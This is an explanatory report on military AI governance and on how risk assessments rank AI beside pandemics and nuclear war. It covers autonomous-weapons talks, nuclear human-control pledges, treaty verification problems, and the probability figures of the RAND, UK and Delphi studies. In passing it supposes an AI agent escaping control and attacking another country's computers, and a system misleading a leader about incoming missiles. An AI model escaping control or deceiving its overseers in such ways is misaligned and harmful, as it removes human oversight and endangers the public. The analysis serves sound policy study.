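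The International Committee of the Red Cross was more critical and said governments had missed an opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, as A News also reported. The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants similar rules. It counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. In October, 163 countries had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

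The United States and Russia reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. The best argument for this view is that the law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon, and a ban could rule out weapons that aim more accurately than people. But existing law doesn't specify how much a person must know about a target before activating a weapon, which is the main point in dispute. It might therefore be enough to punish a deliberate massacre but leave it much less clear who is responsible when a drone misidentifies a bus.

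The convention works by consensus, so one government can block what 163 want. Supporters could instead negotiate through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start the process. Governments went outside the convention in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel mines. The resulting treaty reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers might likewise restrain its members only until they felt threatened.

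### Human control over nuclear weapons

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons than over drones. The United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons in 2022. In November 2024, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These promises are political statements that no treaty enforces, but they are fairly credible because few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without their approval.

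Trump and Xi seemed to go further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A general could order an invasion and then let drones choose every target without breaking the narrower rule.

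VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's reported remarks don't specifically mention nuclear launches. Two months earlier, Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reports. Those plans are compatible with the agreement if human involvement means only that someone gives the first order.

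The two governments now have a regular forum for discussing AI. They held its first session in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it, and the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting major AI incidents, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (in Chinese). They scheduled the next session for 27 November, but there appears to be no public report that it took place.

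Bessent's aims for the dialogue included preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models and keeping human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. If an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, an incident channel could help by letting the first country's government explain that it hadn't ordered the attack. But the economic officials who run the dialogue don't command nuclear forces. The dialogue would be more useful for preventing war if military officers took part and agreed in advance which incidents to report.

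### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

Rivals could check each other's compliance with nuclear treaties partly because missiles are large, expensive and slow to build. New START, which expired in February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country could watch the other's launch sites by satellite, and until 2020 inspectors visited bases, picked a missile and counted the warheads on it.

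Suppose a treaty banned software that selects targets without human approval, and a state secretly installed it on 10% of its drones. Inspectors who checked the software on 30 drones chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9³⁰). But software, unlike a missile force, can be removed and restored overnight. The state could load permitted software before the visit and put the banned version back the next day, and inspectors would find nothing even if they checked every drone.

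Inspections to verify a treaty could reveal military secrets. Few armies would hand over software that shows how a drone recognises a tank, because it could help an enemy disguise its tanks. Even with full access, inspectors couldn't predict everything a machine-learning model would do just by reading it, so they would have to test it in many conditions. The permitted and banned versions of a system might also differ in only one setting.

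Hardware would be easier to inspect. Investigators in Ukraine examined the wreckage of drones that had no antenna and so couldn't receive approval for a target after launch. A treaty could therefore require a working radio link, but having one wouldn't prove that anyone used it, and armies want autonomy largely because enemies jam their links. A treaty could also require control stations to keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack. Investigators could check the records after a suspicious strike, but only if the army that carried it out let them.

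Inspectors would have more success with the largest AI models, because training them takes huge data centres whose construction and power supply are hard to hide. Such inspections would do little to control drones, whose software needs far less computing power.

States seem to have largely obeyed the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, even though it has no inspectors. This may be because armies never had much need for such lasers. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for two decades. Limits on autonomous drones would be harder to enforce without inspections than the ban on blinding lasers, because armies at war already want these drones.

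## How risk assessments rank AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

Governments have limited money and attention for preventing catastrophes, so it matters how AI weaponisation ranks against older dangers. Several governments, researchers and foundations have listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most of them compare different things, though, and few give a numerical estimate of the risk from AI.

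### The 2023 Statement on AI Risk

The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement, hosted on the Center for AI Safety's website, that hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed on 30 May 2023. It called preventing human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists at the time, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

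The signatories made a claim about priorities, not likelihood. Someone could sign while believing that a pandemic is far more likely than an AI disaster, because a small chance of extinction can matter as much as a large chance of a smaller disaster. To use invented numbers, a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll, eight million, as a 40% chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million. Many people would give extinction even more weight because it would also prevent future generations.

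The sentence includes no probability, date or cause. "Extinction from AI" could refer to a system that escapes human control or to a person who uses AI to make a pathogen, in which case the AI risk is also a pandemic risk. The comparison is also uneven, because a pandemic or a nuclear war counts as a societal-scale risk even if most people survive it, as they did in 1918, while the signatories mentioned only extinction for AI.

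Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, listed weaponisation at the time among the important and urgent AI risks besides extinction. The statement therefore doesn't directly rank weaponisation, although a weapon could cause extinction.

Critics pointed out that some signatories ran companies that kept building the technology and stood to gain if the public thought it very powerful. This objection is much weaker against the many academics who signed. Other critics wanted scientists to concentrate on harms that AI was already causing. Even if every signatory was sincere, the signatures show that many experts took extinction seriously but don't show how likely any of them thought it was.

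### What Congress asked for and what RAND delivered

The US Congress had already ordered a more detailed comparison in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act, as quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one involving events that could seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Its definition of existential risk is narrower than usual because it leaves out a permanent dictatorship that most people survive.

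A U.S. Senate bill on the subject listed pandemics and nuclear war together with "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, and intentional threats plainly include weapons.

The U.S. Code required the Department of Homeland Security to report within a year of 23 December 2022, and requires it to do so again every ten years. Ten years is a long interval for AI, since a report from a decade ago would predate every language model discussed so far. The Code's *Report required* section requires officials to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. Congress also wanted a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether the risk would rise or fall significantly over the next ten years.

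The department commissioned the work from a research centre run by RAND, an American think tank. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroids and comets. It gives fairly solid numbers for the natural hazards. For example, the yearly chance of a volcanic supereruption is about one in 15,000, and an asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once in ten million years. For nuclear war, it reports estimates for this century ranging from negligible to over 80%. It calls the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gives no figure.

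Willis and colleagues described how each catastrophe might unfold and looked for points where somebody could intervene, rather than building the assessment around probabilities. They thought there was too little evidence to estimate probabilities for several of the risks, and that asking experts to guess wouldn't help much with a danger as new as AI. They also thought that ranking the risks by probability would hide more than it revealed, because volcanoes, wars and software cause harm in such different ways.

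This is a reasonable way to find remedies, but it doesn't fully answer the question Congress asked. An official dividing a budget between vaccines and AI testing must still judge which danger is greater. If nobody provides an estimate, the official will rely on their own implicit one. Even a very wide range, like the one for nuclear war, would have shown how far apart the experts were.

Willis and colleagues found that AI could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and could also destabilise economies, governments and infrastructure. They considered a machine causing a nuclear detonation by itself the least likely scenario for nuclear war, and a false warning misleading a human leader much more likely. Their argument about pandemics is less convincing. It relies partly on the 2022 search for toxic molecules, which has little bearing on pandemics because poisons don't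 spread from person to person.

Willis and colleagues concluded that there was "simply inadequate evidence" that AI's added effects would lead to global catastrophe in the period they studied. They warn readers not to treat low confidence in an estimate as a low probability, so their conclusion doesn't mean the danger is small. Their assessment also predates the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's 2026 tests in biology, so a new one would have more evidence to draw on.

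### Britain's two lists

The British government publishes likelihoods for some catastrophes, but it deals with AI partly in a separate document. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of an internal security assessment and covers the most serious risks to the country. The 2025 edition contained 89 risks, each with a "reasonable worst-case scenario", according to BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary for business emergency planners. Of the risks with a catastrophic impact, officials considered a pandemic the most likely and large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents less likely.

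*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK government, puts the likelihood of a catastrophic pandemic at 5–25%. Its scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms.

In 2023, UK officials warned that AI could spread harmful misinformation or make the economy less competitive, according to the BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. By July 2026 they were more concerned with cyberattacks, which AI was making more sophisticated and more common. That month they added seven risks to the register, including a range of cyber threats, according to Defence Online (2026).

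AI could also contribute to risks listed under other names. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) had an entry for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. A faulty AI warning system could cause such a miscalculation, but officials would still classify it under that entry.

The UK government's general assessment of AI is in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 medium- and long-term risks. It lists the effects of AI's use and capability under technology and cyber security.

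Two lists make sense for emergency planners, because a hospital has to prepare for poisoned patients whatever software the poisoner used. But the lists don't show whether officials think AI or a pandemic is more dangerous, because one treats AI as a gradual trend and the other treats a pandemic as a sudden event.

### Rankings without probabilities

The World Economic Forum bases its 2026 *Global Risks Report* on a survey in which people from business, government, universities and other fields rate how severe they expect various risks to be in the short and long term. The results measure how worried these influential people are, so a moderate harm that nearly everyone expects can outrank a much deadlier one that most think unlikely. They are poor evidence about whether an engineered pandemic is more likely than a nuclear war.

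The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs, has published its Doomsday Clock since 1947. A board of specialists decides how close to set the hands to midnight, which represents global catastrophe. In 2026, as in other recent years, the board considered nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and AI together. Because the board combines them into a single time, the clock can't show how much each contributed. Readers have to look for that in the board's published reasons.

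The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that has published lists of catastrophic risks since 2012, comes closest to addressing weaponisation. The introduction to its *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* (2026) lists the military use of AI, rather than AI in general, alongside weapons of mass destruction, climate change and biodiversity collapse. It also warns that governments can't deal with these risks in isolation.

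The political scientist Denise Garcia wrote the chapter on AI, which the Global Challenges Foundation published online as *Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter is entirely about military decisions. She thinks the most serious long-term risk is AI in nuclear command and control, because it could cause false alarms, give hackers a way in and make states doubt that they could retaliate. She also worries that faster operations will leave commanders less time to think, and that nobody will be clearly responsible when an AI system causes harm.

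Garcia chose almost the opposite subject to that of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has no chapter on military use. Someone who read only Garcia would get a very different idea of what "AI risk" means from someone who read only the report.

Some of her claims go further than the public evidence. She writes that the speed of AI-enabled operations is making human judgement increasingly peripheral to conflict. That may be true of some targeting in Gaza, if the anonymous officers are right, but governments still say that people make the decisions, and outsiders can't verify this. She gives no probabilities, so her chapter is more useful for understanding what could go wrong than for ranking the risks.

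### A 21% chance of catastrophe?

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives probabilities. It surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. Experts assessed only the risks they said they knew about, which for 84 of them included weapons and cyberattacks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the following five years.

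On average, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't show where the true risk probably lies, because all the experts could be wrong in the same direction.

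The average fell to 12% in a second scenario, in which organisations and governments made pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this description brief, so one expert may have pictured better computer security and another an international treaty. The nine-point drop suggests the experts thought ordinary measures would help a lot, but it doesn't show which ones.

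These figures depend heavily on the severity threshold. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. A cyberattack ten times as costly as NotPetya would be right at the financial threshold even if it killed nobody. Each expert gave one set of probabilities for all kinds of harm together, so an average of 21% could consist of 19 points for financial losses and 2 for mass death, or the reverse.

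The full threshold is easy to miss in news coverage. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of dangerous AI capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", although it gave the threshold further down.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other problems with their scale. A loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". Catastrophic harms may not all be equally bad, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The category of weapons and cyberattacks includes both governments' autonomous weapons programmes and lone attackers with off-the-shelf tools, so the 21% can't show which worried the experts more.

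The experts may also have been unusually worried, since some volunteered for the study and all of them rated subjects they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues reply that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but so would a figure of 3%. On the other hand, people outside the field may know too little to tell one AI risk from another.

All the experts, whatever their expertise, could also answer a simpler question about which three AI risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were in the top three for 26.8% of experts, the highest share for any risk. This is better evidence of how the risks rank than the 21% figure is of how large they are. But all 24 risks on the list were AI risks, so the study can't show how any of them compares with a natural pandemic or a nuclear war.

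### Forecasts of much larger disasters

Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues report estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. The best known, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, brought together specialists and people with strong forecasting records.

The gap exists mainly because the tournaments counted only much larger disasters, with about 800 million deaths instead of one million. Larger disasters are usually rarer. If a disaster ten times as deadly is always ten times less likely, a 21% chance of a million deaths implies about a 0.026% chance of 800 million (21% ÷ 800), which is within the tournaments' range. This calculation shows only that the two sets of numbers could both be right, and it relies on a generous reading of the Delphi study that treats the whole 21% as a forecast of deaths.

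The respondents also differed, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. Specialists may be more worried because they know more, or they may have chosen their field because they were already worried. Good forecasters have a better record on ordinary political and economic questions, but nobody has a record of predicting events that kill 800 million people. Many participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so their low figures call for some caution.

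The table puts these estimates beside those for other catastrophes. The figures look comparable until one reads what each event is.

| Event | Source of the estimate | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| AI weapons or cyberattacks cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | Saeri and colleagues | 21.0% |
| AI causes about 800 million deaths by 2030 | Forecasting tournaments | 0.01–0.35% |
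| A pandemic gives up to half the UK population symptoms | UK government | 5–25% |
| A nuclear war takes place this century | Estimates cited by Willis and colleagues | Negligible to over 80% |
| A volcanic supereruption takes place in a given year | Willis and colleagues | 0.0067% |

Converting the figures to the same period makes them only partly comparable. If the yearly chance of an event stays constant, the many-actors formula also works with years in place of people. It gives a supereruption about a 0.2% chance over the 30 years that Congress asked about. The same method turns 21% in five years into 76% in 30 years (1 − 0.79⁶), but it assumes that neither AI nor the defences against it will change until the 2050s, which is unrealistic. Converting the periods also doesn't make estimates of financial loss comparable with estimates of deaths.

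The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has since asked narrower questions that avoid some of these difficulties. In one study, it asked experts and experienced forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic caused by people, both under current conditions and if AI reached particular levels of biological skill. They expected the AI skills to raise the risk considerably and safeguards to remove much of the increase. In another, it asked about the chance of a nuclear war with a very large death toll and about policies that might reduce that chance.

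The epidemic study is probably the best model for comparing AI with other dangers. It keeps the event and the threshold the same and changes only the AI, so the difference between the participants' answers is the risk they attribute to AI. This makes it clear what they were estimating, but they could still be badly wrong, since their companion forecasts for the laboratory trial with beginners were much too high.

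### Hazard or risk factor?

In the epidemic study, AI is a *risk factor*, meaning that it makes another catastrophe more likely or worse. In the tournaments, it is a *hazard*, a separate danger with its own death toll.

Weaponised AI can be a hazard in itself or a risk factor for other hazards. An AI agent that spread across the internet and wrecked power stations would be a hazard, as would a swarm of autonomous drones. A language model that helped someone make a virus would be a risk factor for a pandemic, and so would a system that misled a president about incoming missiles for nuclear war. Willis and colleagues treat AI as both. They give it its own chapter and list human disempowerment as a possible outcome, but they also call it a "risk multiplier" for other dangers. Their chart of all the risks shows AI's effects on existing risks separately from the danger of an uncontrolled AI that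 is as capable as people.

A multiplier matters most when the original risk is high. If a catastrophe has probability *p* without AI, and AI multiplies that by *m*, then AI adds

p × (m − 1)

Doubling a 0.5% risk adds half a percentage point, while raising a 10% risk by a tenth adds a full point. A small effect on a more likely catastrophe can therefore matter more than a large effect on a less likely one. This may be partly why Maas and colleagues worried more about AI's influence on nuclear weapons than about drone swarms.

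AI can also reduce a risk, which makes the multiplier less than one. Willis and colleagues mention that AI could help develop vaccines, detect outbreaks and track asteroids. If AI cut a 1% risk of a pandemic by a fifth through better vaccines but raised it by half by helping attackers, the risk would be 1.2% (1% × 0.8 × 1.5). Counting only the help to attackers would give 1.5%.

Whether AI is a hazard or a risk factor also affects the choice of remedies. Willis and colleagues suggest safer AI systems and human oversight in their table of ways to reduce each risk, but they enter "not applicable" for AI under response and recovery because its effects are too uncertain. That seems right for a hazard nobody can describe yet but wrong for a risk factor, because doctors would treat victims of an AI-designed virus much as they would those of any other new virus. The table's pandemic measures, such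 as developing medical countermeasures faster, would therefore also protect people from some AI weapons.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Mixing hazards and risk factors in one list can produce a total that is too high. Suppose an analyst gives nuclear war a 1.0% chance over some period, a pandemic 1.0% and AI 0.6%, for a total of 2.6%. The first two estimates might already include 0.5 percentage points for wars that begin with a faulty AI warning and pandemics that begin with AI-designed viruses. In that case, the AI estimate counts those 0.5 points again and adds only 0.1 for other disasters, such as a runaway cyber agent.

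| Event | Would happen without AI | Due to AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Pandemic | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| A disaster from AI alone | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any of these | 1.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

If no two of the events can happen together, the true total is 2.1%, and the analyst's 2.6% is almost a quarter too high. If they can happen together and are independent, the total is slightly lower, at 2.09% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.999). Nearly all of the error comes from the repeated line. Leaving out the AI line altogether would also be wrong, though by less, because the total would miss the 0.1%.

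The table supports two rankings of AI. As a separate event, AI comes last, with a tenth of the probability of nuclear war. As a cause, it accounts for 0.6 of the 2.1 points, or nearly 30% of the total. The first ranking is more useful to people who run hospitals or shelters, and the second to people who regulate AI. People who disagree about whether AI belongs beside nuclear war may be using different rankings.

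Actual assessments aren't detailed enough to fill in a table like this, but their categories do overlap in this way. In the Delphi study, the estimated chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for the overlapping category of weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of at least one of the two would be between 21.5%, if every case of the second were also a case of the first, and 42.5%, if none were.

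Adding up the whole list would be worse. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the sum would be at least 180%, an impossible probability. Treating the 18 as independent would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but this is also unreliable because one event could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing any such conclusion. They didn't estimate the joint probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

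Even a careful analyst can count the same risk twice when a catastrophe needs more than one cause. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1.0%, but would be 0.5% without military AI or 0.4% without a new nuclear arms race. AI then accounts for 0.5 percentage points and the arms race for 0.6, which add up to more than the whole risk. Both figures are correct, but they overlap because some of the wars would need both causes, and removing either would prevent them. For example, a false alarm from an AI system might start a war only if both sides had put extra missiles on alert.

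For this reason, a percentage "due to AI" is best read as how much the risk would fall if the AI were absent or safe, rather than as a share of the blame. A government needs that figure to decide how much to spend on making AI safer. No assessment described here gives it for both pandemics and nuclear war with the same severity threshold and over the same period.
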